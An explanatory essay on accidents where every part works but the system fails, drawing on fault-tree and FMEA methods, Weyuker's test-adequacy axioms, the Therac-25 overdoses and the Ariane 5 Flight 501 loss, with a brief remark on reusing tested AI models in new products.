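# Accidents without component failure: Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander, reused software and reused AI models

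## What it means for parts to work and a system to fail

An engineered system can fail even though none of its parts has broken. On 4 June 1996, on its first flight, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. It veered because both of its inertial reference systems, the units that compute the rocket's attitude and velocity, had run into the same software error and shut down. Their specification required them to shut down after any such error. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), called them "two still healthy critical units".

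In what engineers call a component-interaction accident, the combined behaviour of components causes a loss even though none of them failed. Such accidents have occurred since the 1980s in medical machines, spacecraft and other software-controlled equipment. The same problem now arises when a developer reuses an AI model that passed its tests in one product in another. Whether any part failed in a given case depends on what counts as a part and what counts as failure.

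### Components, specifications and requirements

In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) use the example of a doorbell, which consists of a push button with its switch, a battery, wire and an electromagnet-driven bell. Each of these is a component, meaning a part with its own specification. To its manufacturer, though, the bell is itself a system, made of a clapper and a coil. Vesely and colleagues leave the analyst to decide how small a part to consider and how much of the surroundings to include.

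A specification is a written description of what a component must do. For the bell, this might be to ring at a certain loudness when the battery supplies six volts. A requirement is what the whole system needs to work safely, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In this example, somebody in the house must hear the visitor. A component failure occurs when a component does not meet its specification.

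Flow-down means copying system requirements into the specifications of the components. If the family spends its evenings in a back room with the door shut, someone has to work out how loud the bell must be to be heard there and put that figure in the order. NASA, the US space agency, instructs its software engineers to break high-level requirements into smaller ones, allocate these to subsystems and components, and check each level against the one above before going further. People do this work and can leave something out. For example, whoever orders the bell may not know about the back room.

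Context is everything around a component that shapes its inputs and the effect of its outputs. For the bell, that includes the battery, the thickness of the walls and the television. Reuse means putting a component that was built and assessed for one context into another. The family reuses the bell when they move from a flat to a farmhouse and take it with them. It rings as loudly as before, so it has not failed, but nobody hears it.

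### Two checks, and two properties

Verification checks whether a part matches its specification, while validation checks whether that specification is what the system needs. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, says verification proves that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". To verify a product, engineers gather evidence for every "shall" in its specification. To validate it, they put it in its intended environment, if possible with the people who will use it, and compare its behaviour with what those people expected. A technician can verify the bell on a workbench with a sound meter, but validating it requires one person to sit in the back room while another presses the button.

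Systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, and NASA's main advice for preventing this is to work out early, with the users, how they will operate the system. But validation in NASA's sense compares the product with the expectations that customers and users have expressed, so both checks can miss a need that nobody thought to express. Validation also holds only for the environment where it was done. When a component is moved to a new context, its verification record stays the same, but its validation may no longer apply.

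Reliability and safety differ in much the same way. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a valve to explain this in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*. She adopts a standard definition of reliability, the ability "to perform its required functions under stated conditions for a specified period of time". An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve, but its safety depends on the plant it is in and what happens there when it closes. A lock that never lets a door open is extremely reliable, but it is a hazard on a fire exit. A gas heater that shuts off whenever its flame flickers is unreliable but fairly safe.

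Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and she calls it misguided to assign a safety level to a software component in isolation from its use, as some international standards do. The valve example does seem to show that only a system can sensibly be called safe. Component assessments still have value, since the safety of the plant may well depend on whether the valve closes when it should.

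### Predicting safety from part failures

Before the 1980s, engineers mostly estimated how likely a system was to fail by starting with how often its parts broke. They had good reason to, because pumps, relays and amplifiers wear out at measurable rates, which can be combined to make a prediction for the whole system.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a part and works out what happens to the system if that part breaks. The analyst lists each component, the probability that it fails, the ways in which it can fail (its failure modes), the share of failures that falls to each mode, and the effect of each mode on the system. Vesely and colleagues do this for two amplifiers wired in parallel, each of which fails with probability 0.001:

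- They put 90 per cent of the failures down to an "open" circuit. The other amplifier then carries on alone, and the system survives.
- Short circuits account for 5 per cent, and a short in either amplifier disables the whole system.
- The remaining 5 per cent covers 28 rarer modes. The authors do not know what each of these would do, so they cautiously count them all as fatal.

Each amplifier thus contributes 0.00005 to the probability of system failure through short circuits and 0.00005 through other failures, for a total of 0.0002 from the pair. A cruder method, which assumes that any part failure causes the system to fail, adds the two amplifiers' failure probabilities and gives 0.002, ten times as much.

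Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from the accident back to its causes. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed it in 1961 to evaluate the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, and Boeing later adapted it for computers. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, such as "the bell does not ring when a visitor presses the button", then looks for its immediate causes, then their causes, and so on down to basic component failures.

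Junctions called gates connect the levels. Under an OR-gate any one cause is enough, so a flat battery, a cut wire, a stuck clapper or a dirty switch will each silence the bell. Under an AND-gate all the causes must occur together. A power plant in the handbook loses its on-site direct current only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. To find the probability of the event at the top, the analyst adds the probabilities under an OR-gate, if they are small, and multiplies those under an AND-gate, if the causes are independent.

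Organisations differed in how much they trusted these figures. Early in the Apollo programme, the calculated probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was unacceptably low. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), this result put NASA off numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, had been teaching the subject to its staff and contractors since 1975, and the 1981 handbook grew out of that course.

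### What a second unit is worth

The usual remedy for an unreliable part is to fit two of them. What this achieves depends on a rule that holds for any two units A and B:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose that each unit fails on a given mission with probability 0.001. If the units are independent, the probability that B fails is still 0.001 when A has failed, so the probability that both fail is 0.000001. Losing both is then a thousand times less likely than losing one. This argument is sound for parts that wear out separately, but even there it needs care. For the two amplifiers, an analyst who ignored short circuits would also calculate 0.000001, while the FMEA figure is two hundred times that.

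Now suppose both units run the same program, with the same design error, on the same data. The error has no effect until a particular input arrives, and then A and B both fail. The second factor in the formula is therefore 1, and the probability that this error disables both units is q, the probability that the input arrives. Neither the spare nor any further copies reduce q. Even if q is only 0.0001, the shared error is a hundred times as likely to disable both units as two separate breakdowns are.

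A wear-out failure rate depends mostly on the unit itself, while q depends on where the unit is used. A program may run for years in a system where the triggering input never occurs, then move to one where it occurs on every run. On Ariane 5, the rocket's ordinary flight path produced the triggering input for both units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the standby unit stopped for the same reason as the active one, one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier.

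Vesely and colleagues knew that failures are not always independent. In their textbook, they tell the analyst to define the second input of an AND-gate as "B given the occurrence of A" wherever one failure affects the other. They also warn against being impressed by very small results. In their example, an analyst considers only events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, doubles the equipment, and calculates a failure probability of 1 in 1,000,000. Events of about 1 in 10,000, which the analysis left out, now determine how often the system fails. When a calculation yields something like 10 to the power of minus 16, they write, the system will fail "in a way not considered".

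Leveson goes further in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. She argues that engineers developed FMEA and fault trees to cope with random wear-out in hardware, and that these techniques are not very effective against design errors, the only errors software has. Her objection seems right about the numbers, since counts of worn-out parts don't supply a probability for a design error, but a little too strong about the method. An analyst can draw a fault-tree box for "both computers reject the same valid input", but somebody has to think of it first, and Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. An analyst who stops at the failures for which data exist, as Vesely and colleagues recommend when the aim is a numerical estimate, will tend to leave design errors out.

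### Losses without a broken part

A system can fail when its parts all work but interact badly. Vesely and colleagues separate such cases from breakages by distinguishing a "fault" from a "failure". In their example, General Beauregard sent an officer a message during an early battle of the American Civil War, then an amended message, then a further amendment, each by a different rider. All three riders arrived, so none had failed, but they arrived in the wrong order, and the battle went worse as a result. Similarly, a drawbridge can open at the wrong moment because its attendant mistimes the signal. Vesely and colleagues call this a command fault, in which a component operates properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

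Parts can also conflict without any timing problem. One of the handbook's authors once worked as a draftsman on minesweepers, where separate groups drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing. When they combined the drawings for the gyro room, they found that a drain from the deck above kept the door from opening properly.

The other way is for a sound part to be used in conditions it was not designed for. The handbook's example is a tank that bursts when the pressure exceeds its design limit. Vesely and colleagues call this a secondary fault and generally count it as a component failure, since the tank did burst. But the tank met its specification. Calling this a component failure leads investigators to look at the welds, when the mistake was connecting the tank to a pipe whose pressure was too high for it.

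A pressure tank's limit is a known number, but a piece of software's limit may be a side effect of how a programmer stored a value. Unless someone writes that limit down, the next user can't check whether the new context exceeds it. NASA's handbook, in *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, tells engineers not to rely on the "pedigree" a reused product earned in its original application, and to requalify the product if the new environment is more extreme. The partners in the Ariane project had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification for its inertial reference systems, and nobody tested the units against that trajectory.

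## The Therac-25 and the first theory of test adequacy, 1985 to 1988

Ten years before Ariane 5, software reused from earlier products was involved in a series of accidents. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Clinics installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. There was no official investigation, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so the record of how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

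The Therac-25's software contained plain programming errors, so this was not a component-interaction accident in the sense defined above. The case matters here because one of those errors was also in an earlier machine, where it hurt nobody.

### Three machines and one program

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped "flattener" spread into an even beam. The flattener absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path, or a mirror that let the operator aim with ordinary light while the beam was off. The main danger was that the machine might fire the high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

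AECL had built the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company, CGR. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, devices that stop the beam whatever the computer does. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all of it in hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. AECL also reused Therac-20 routines for electron treatment, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing.

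In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of the new Therac-25 with a fault tree. The analysts left out any remaining programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL did not justify either number. The probabilities seem to cover only computer breakdowns, so the tree left out the case of a working computer running a faulty program.

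### The overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates, because the machine did not record them and later simulations at different clinics gave very different results.

| Date and clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome for the patient | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Never established |
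| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November | Never established |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery | Never established |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later | Software error in editing |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose three weeks later | The same error |
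| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications; already terminally ill | A different software error |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL first looked for a hardware cause. Its engineers suspected a faulty microswitch that reported the turntable's position, although they could not reproduce the fault. They changed the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn a few months later, the hospital did not suspect the machine, and its physicist later cited that figure as one reason. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL got the number by multiplying the switch's failure probability by those of other interlocks, a calculation that leaves out the software.

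Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler clinic, found the first software error. In both Tyler accidents the operator had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor back up to correct it. The screen showed the settings as verified, and she turned on the beam. In the first accident the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. It showed 6 units delivered out of 202 because its radiation detectors were overloaded and gave a low reading. Pauses were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. After the second accident Hager and the operator tried to recreate what she had done, and found that the malfunction depended on how fast she typed.

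When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the entry as complete and began setting the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds. It should have checked for changes throughout that time, but a coding error made it check only during the first part. If the operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom line within the 8 seconds, the magnet-setting code missed the change, but another part of the program, running at the same time, detected it and moved the turntable. The beam was then still set for X-rays while the turntable was in the electron position, and the program did not check that the two matched.

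The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before this happened. Operators get faster with practice, so the input that triggered the error probably became more common over time. The operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in a given use, could therefore shift without any change to the machine or the clinic.

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. Before each treatment, the program repeatedly ran a setup routine, and each run added one to a stored number. The program checked the turntable only if this number was not zero. The number was stored in one byte, which holds values up to 255, so on every 256th run it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those runs, and the beam came on at full energy with the aiming mirror in its path.

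### The same error on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. His centre used it to train radiation therapists. Whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran for months without trouble. Borger found that students made more mistakes and corrected them in more inventive ways, and that certain editing sequences blew the fuses. The cause was the same error that had killed the patients at Tyler, but the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that monitored the electron beam and prevented it from turning on.

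The Therac-20 had injured no one through this error, and that record depended on the program and the circuits together. AECL reused the program without the circuits. Users in Chicago often entered the input that triggered the error, but the rest of the machine protected the patients. The blown fuses were evidence of the fault, though nobody connected them with the software until the Tyler accidents.

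The claim that every part met its specification is therefore false for at least the three Therac-25 accidents with a known cause. The beam did not match what the screen showed. It is hard to say more, because a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained of an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications. The evidence about reuse is also limited, since Leveson and Turner trace only the Tyler error to the Therac-20 and give no origin for the rollover error.

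Leveson and Turner think the individual errors mattered less than a design in which one software error could kill a patient. The second Yakima accident seems to support this view, since correcting the Tyler error alone would have left the rollover error in place. The FDA took a similar view and in February 1987 asked for hardware interlocking of the turntable. AECL's final repair plan included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. Leveson and Turner also regard the case as unusual, because most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the software's requirements rather than errors in its code.

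AECL had told users that it tested the Therac-25 software for 2,700 hours. When they asked what this meant, the quality assurance manager said it meant "2,700 hours of use". AECL had mostly tested the complete machine and had done little testing of the separate parts of the program. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because it has already been used extensively.

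### When a program has had enough testing

Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist at New York University, worked on the general form of this problem during the same years, without reference to the Therac-25. In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986), she asked how anyone can tell that a program has been tested enough. Companies commonly stopped testing when the scheduled time ran out or when all their test cases ran without showing an error, but neither rule reveals much about the tests themselves.

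What she wanted was a good "adequacy criterion", a rule that decides whether a set of tests is sufficient. Three well-known ones measure how much of a program the tests run:

- Statement adequacy requires the tests to run every statement in the program.
- Branch adequacy requires them to take every branch, so that each yes-or-no decision goes both ways at least once.
- Path adequacy requires them to follow every complete route through the program.

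Weyuker proposed eight axioms that any test adequacy criterion ought to satisfy. Some are simple. For example, running no tests is never adequate, and adding tests to an adequate set never makes it inadequate. The last two concern programs made of parts.

Under Axiom 7, antidecomposition, a set of tests can be adequate for a program even though the values that reach one of its components during those tests are not adequate for testing that component. Weyuker counts any unbroken stretch of the program's statements as a component, whether or not it has its own specification. Her example is a program with a sorting routine that only receives data already in order. Even exhaustive tests of the whole program would hardly test the routine's ability to sort. If the routine is reused in a program that passes it unsorted data, the earlier tests are little help.

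The Therac-20 is a looser fit than it may appear, because in Chicago the difficult input did reach the component and the protective circuits dealt with the consequences. In the sorting example, that input never reaches the component. In both cases, tests of the whole system make the component look better than it is.

Conversely, under Axiom 8, anticomposition, there exist programs P and Q and a set of tests T such that T is adequate for P, and the outputs that P produces from T are adequate for Q, but T is not adequate for P followed by Q. Weyuker reasoned that joining two programs adds complexity and interactions. Without this axiom, a team could test the smallest modules and stop without testing how they work together.

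### Counting the paths

A small shop program shows the effect. Its first module takes £10 off the price if the customer is a member and otherwise leaves the price alone. Its second module insures the parcel for the price it receives if the order is going abroad, and otherwise does nothing. Each module has two paths, and two tests with a £50 order cover them all:

- A member orders to a home address. The first module cuts the price to £40, and the second does nothing.
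- A non-member orders from abroad. The first module leaves the price at £50, and the second insures the parcel for £50.

Both results are right, and each module has run both of its paths. But the joined program has 2 × 2 = 4 paths, and the tests covered two of them. One untested path, for a non-member at home, is harmless. On the other, a member abroad gets £50 worth of goods insured for £40. If the shop needs every parcel insured for its full value, the program is wrong, although each module meets its specification.

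Ten such modules in a row have 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, paths. Two tests can cover both paths of every module, one taking the first path each time and the other the second, but they leave 1,022 paths through the whole sequence untested. A computer can run 1,024 tests quickly, but thirty modules have more than a billion paths, and a loop adds a new path for each extra time it can repeat.

The shop's two tests also take every branch of the joined program, so they satisfy branch adequacy. Weyuker found that neither branch nor statement adequacy, then the two most widely used criteria, satisfies anticomposition. Both criteria met only five of her eight axioms.

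The count can also exaggerate the danger. In Weyuker's example for path adequacy, the first program turns any number below 11 into 0 and any other into 1, and the second checks whether its input is 0. The joined program has four paths, but only two can run because the first program's output determines which branch the second takes. The tests 10 and 11 cover those two, and they count as inadequate only because the definition also requires tests for the two impossible paths. Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, treat this as a defect of path-based criteria in general, since no set of tests can satisfy them for such a program. Errors, like the one in the shop, also often involve only two modules, and trying every pair of choices takes far fewer than 1,024 tests.

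### How much an old test is worth

Weyuker added axioms in *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria* (1988) to rule out other unsuitable notions of adequacy. The axioms specify what a good criterion should be like, and Weyuker proved which criteria satisfy them. They prove nothing about a particular program. Adequacy also differs from correctness, because a correct program may have had too little testing and an adequately tested one may still contain errors.

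Both axioms about parts begin with "there exist", so one bad pair of programs is enough to make them true. They refute the general rule that tested parts make a tested whole, but they don't show how often it fails. Rosenblum made this objection in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* (1997), where he called the axioms "undeniably true" but said that they describe the worst case and not the general one. The axioms also assume that tests either satisfy a criterion completely or fail it, while testers rarely reach 100 per cent. And they cover only programs joined end to end, which is not how most modular software works. The Tyler error arose between two tasks running at the same time, so it falls outside Weyuker's model.

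Rosenblum proposed judging a component's tests by the program that uses it. Suppose a criterion divides a component's possible inputs into four groups and requires one test from each. The old tests cover all four. The new program also sends inputs from all four groups, but in the fourth group it uses none of the values that the old tests tried. For this program, the old tests cover only three groups out of four, or 75 per cent. Conversely, Rosenblum showed that tests that fall short for the component in general may be complete for a program that uses only part of it.

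Rosenblum's measure partly answers how much an earlier test is still worth. The percentage shows coverage, not the chance of an accident, and calculating it requires knowing which inputs the new program will send. It is also based only on a component's inputs. If a Therac-20 and a Therac-25 received the same keystrokes, the measure would not reflect that only the Therac-20 had a circuit to stop the beam.

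In her 1986 paper, Weyuker considered letting a program's intended use decide how much testing is enough, but she decided against it because features that nobody is going to use "have a way of becoming used". Her example was a text formatter that testers check only for secretaries writing letters, and that a manager then gives to programmers. She suggested that testers who have covered only certain uses might say so in the specification and tell the user to treat other uses as untested. Such a note would now count as an assumption of use, a condition on the context that must hold for an earlier assessment to remain valid. Weyuker returned to reused components in a 1998 article on Ariane 5.

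## Ariane 5 Flight 501, June 1996

Weyuker's sorting routine had only ever received data that was already in order. Similarly, the inertial reference system (SRI) of Ariane 5 had flown only on Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly. The European Space Agency (ESA) and CNES, the French space agency, were in charge of the new rocket, which reused the Ariane 4 SRI almost unchanged, including its software. In *Logiciels*, a talk to French managers, Berry (1996) described this software as a few thousand lines of code that were not especially difficult.

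Within days of the loss, the heads of ESA and CNES appointed the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, a nine-member panel chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The Board started work on 13 June 1996 and reported on 19 July. Search teams found both SRIs in the mangrove swamp and savanna east of the launch pad, and the units' memories still held the details of the error. Engineers also ran the SRI software on a computer with the trajectory data from the flight, and the software failed in the same way.

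### From ignition to break-up

An SRI measures the rocket's movements with laser gyros and accelerometers and processes the measurements on its own computer. It sends the results to the main on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. The two SRIs on Ariane 5 had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a standby. If the on-board computer detected that the active unit had failed, it would switch to the standby, provided the standby was working.

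The times below are measured from H0, the command to ignite the main engine. The lift-off time comes from ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), the agency's first account of the accident, and the other times come from the Board's report.

| Time from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The SRIs enter flight mode, and a 50-second period of continued alignment begins |
| +7.5 s | The boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
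| +36.7 s | The standby SRI shuts down |
| About 0.05 s later | The active SRI shuts down |
| +39 s | The rocket starts to break up |
| +47 s | The alignment function would have stopped |

The problem began in the SRI's alignment function. Before launch, this function uses gravity to work out which way is down and the Earth's rotation to work out which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known place. Once the rocket moves, the function treats the movement as errors in the SRI's sensors, and its results are meaningless. On Flight 501 it was still running 29 seconds after lift-off.

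One of its results was the horizontal bias, or BH, which indicates how precise the alignment remains over time. BH depends on the horizontal velocity that the SRI senses, which is close to zero on the launch pad and climbs in flight. The program stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Flight 501, BH had grown too large for the 16-bit format.

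The program checked the size of a neighbouring variable, the vertical bias, before converting it, but converted the horizontal bias without a check. *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020), an article on a French free-software site, reproduces the code. The program stored any vertical bias above 32,767 as 32,767 and any below −32,768 as −32,768. A vertical bias of 40,000 would therefore have been stored as 32,767, which is wrong but would not have stopped the program. The same value for the horizontal bias would have raised an exception, a signal that interrupts a program when it cannot carry out an instruction.

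The specification required an SRI, after any exception, to report the failure on the data bus linking it to the on-board computer, store the circumstances in permanent memory, and shut down its processor. The standby did this first, and the active unit, which ran the same software, did it moments later, so the on-board computer had no standby to switch to. Accounts of the interval between the two shutdowns differ. The Board gives about 0.05 seconds in its findings, but elsewhere says only that the standby shut down during the 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit's shutdown. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, took this to mean an interval of 72 milliseconds, and FlightGlobal reported 20 milliseconds.

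The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern in place of some of the flight data. The on-board computer treated this pattern as flight data and calculated that the rocket was pointing the wrong way. It swivelled the booster nozzles as far as they would go, and the main engine's nozzle slightly later, to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. The air loads pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed. The rocket was carrying ESA's four Cluster science satellites.

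The flight had otherwise gone more or less to plan. According to *Ariane-5*, an article by de Dalmau and Gigou in ESA's bulletin, the rocket was about 100 metres too low after 30 seconds and was flying at Mach 0.53 instead of the predicted 0.56, both within specification. BH therefore overflowed on an ordinary and, if anything, slow flight.

### Why a launch-pad function ran in flight

On Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running after the SRIs entered flight mode so that controllers could restart a halted countdown without a fresh alignment. Realigning took 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window could close in that time. The SRIs entered flight mode 9 seconds before H0, and at 5 seconds before H0 the launch sequence started operations that took several hours to undo. The feature was meant for a halt between those two moments. More than ten years before Flight 501, the Ariane programme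 decided to let the function run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back full control. Controllers used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

If nobody halted the countdown, the alignment function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. According to Berry, the engineers thought it simpler and safer to leave the code running than to stop it. He did not know where that judgement came from, but he did not find it stupid. The Board doubted that alignment should run after lift-off on any rocket, because its results mean so little then.

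Ariane 5 has a different launch preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The programme kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that the engineers were reluctant to change something that had worked well on Ariane 4. Such caution is sensible because any change to a working program can introduce an error, but the new rocket gave the unchanged program different inputs.

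### Seven variables and the 80 per cent target

The programme aimed to keep the SRI's computer at or below 80 per cent of its capacity. Checking a number before converting it uses some of that capacity, so the engineers did not protect every conversion. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might be too large or too small to convert. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels made this decision jointly.

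The Board's public report does not give the values that BH reached, so this example of how such a margin can disappear uses invented figures. If BH peaked at 8,000 during an Ariane 4 flight, it would be at about a quarter of the limit, and an engineer could fairly call that a large margin. Horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast on Ariane 5. If BH grew in proportion, it would reach 40,000 in the same time, which is over the limit.

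The reasoning for leaving BH unprotected was already flawed on Ariane 4. The Board found that when the partners made this decision, they had not analysed or fully understood which values BH might take after lift-off. Ariane 4 was safe because its trajectory kept BH well below the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight, much as the Therac-20's circuits had protected its patients. Years of successful flights did not reveal that the software depended on the trajectory.

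The Board also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the three unprotected variables. The source code did not refer to any justification for leaving them unprotected. The partners had agreed on the assumption, but the Board said the large volume of documentation left it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately", from outside reviewers.

Berry saw an irony in the 80 per cent target, because if the aim was to save computing time, the engineers could have saved more by removing the useless code than by leaving out its protection. This is a fair criticism of Ariane 5, but it is less fair to the people who first wrote the software, because the code had a use on Ariane 4.

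### Why the SRI shut down

In the Board's view, the decision to stop the processor after the overflow "finally proved fatal". The overflow alone would not have destroyed the rocket. An SRI cannot restart in flight because its attitude is too difficult to recalculate once the processor has stopped.

Shutting down is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault, because a healthy unit can take over. Berry described a rule among space engineers that a failure is not serious as long as the system detects it, and he thought the rule perfectly rational for mechanical equipment. But it depends on a healthy spare, and the second SRI had the same error as the first.

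The Board traced the shutdown rule to a culture within the Ariane programme of dealing only with random hardware failures and assuming that software is correct until shown to be faulty. The Board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. It suggested that the SRIs could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. On the Board's account, those estimates would probably have been good, because the exception came from a calculation that had no purpose in flight.

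### The missing trajectory

The engineers who reused the SRI needed to compare the velocities Ariane 5 would reach with the largest value the software could handle, but the SRI's specification included neither.

The Board's public report gives no reason why the partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI requirements. The omission was a gap in requirements flow-down, because the supplier had no written requirement that the SRI work at Ariane 5's horizontal velocities, and therefore no requirement to test whether it did.

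The specification also omitted the operating limits that resulted from how the programmers had written the software, such as the largest BH it could convert. The Board thought that declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that doing so here would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. In this report's terms, the declaration would have been an assumption of use. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the statement that accompanied the Board's report, ESA promised that equipment makers would report how their products behave, both normally and when they fail, and that the launcher's designers would tell them how the rocket would use those products.

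The way the programme was organised made the software's limits harder to see. De Dalmau and Gigou explained that the programme treated each piece of equipment as a single item. The software inside it appeared only in the list of functions that the equipment had to perform, and nobody outside the supplier studied it in the same detail. The SRI had a specification, a review and a qualification record, but the software inside it had no separate status.

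### The tests that would have found the error

Ariane 5's engineers qualified the flight control system at four levels. They tested each piece of equipment, then the on-board computer's software, then the assembled stages of the rocket, and finally the complete system. At each level, they planned to check whatever the previous one could not cover.

At the equipment stage, the supplier rigorously tested the SRI against environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was likely to produce, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration, so only a real flight can test a sealed SRI completely. Engineers could still have fed the SRI artificial accelerometer signals, calculated from the predicted flight, while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that this test, run either by the supplier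 or as part of the customer's acceptance testing, would have exposed the failure.

This claim looks sound, even though it was made in hindsight. Simulations after the accident used the real trajectory and reproduced the shutdown. The rocket had also flown slightly slower than predicted, so a test based on the predicted flight would probably have pushed BH at least as high.

The other opportunity came at the programme's Functional Simulation Facility, where engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights. In a closed-loop simulation, the steering commands change the simulated rocket's movement, and the new movement determines the next inputs. The tests covered the planned trajectory, less favourable ones, and equipment failures. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced the two SRIs.

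This had not been the original plan. The programme had first decided to connect real SRIs and to replace the signals from their gyros and accelerometers with simulated ones. A more accurate and more expensive option would have put the SRI on a moving table to exercise the gyros. In 1992 the programme reversed its decision and left the SRIs out, for four reasons:

- It considered the SRIs fully qualified by the tests at equipment level.
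- The navigation software in the on-board computer depends on very precise SRI measurements, and the facility's electronics could not produce test signals of that precision.
- Engineers can simulate an SRI's failure modes only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The SRI works in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might have reduced the precision further.

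The Board accepted all four reasons as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. A system test has to show that the whole system works for its particular purpose, and the Board thought it better to give up some accuracy than to leave out critical equipment, since engineers can demonstrate the guidance system's precision in other ways. The Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that the SRI's own qualification, or its use on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5.

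The first of the programme's reasons seems the weakest. Engineers may replace a component with a model once they have checked that earlier tests covered it completely, but here the equipment tests had omitted the trajectory because the specification did. The model could not make up for this because, as ESA acknowledged, the simulations did not account for the alignment function. The facility connected a real SRI to the on-board computer in some open-loop tests, but only to check the wiring and basic communication. The Board was slightly more cautious about the full simulations than about the ground test, writing that including the SRI in the simulations "could" have revealed the failure and that the ground test "would" have done so.

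Reviews were the remaining safeguard. They had found and corrected thousands of problems across the programme, but the reviewers did not fully analyse the limits of the SRI software or notice that the tests could not expose them. The Board called the review process a contributory factor. Berry concluded that the administration of the software was beyond reproach, but that forms do not assess content. The Board seems to have agreed, since it asked that future reviews consider the substance of an argument and not just whether verification had been done.

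### Cost and repairs

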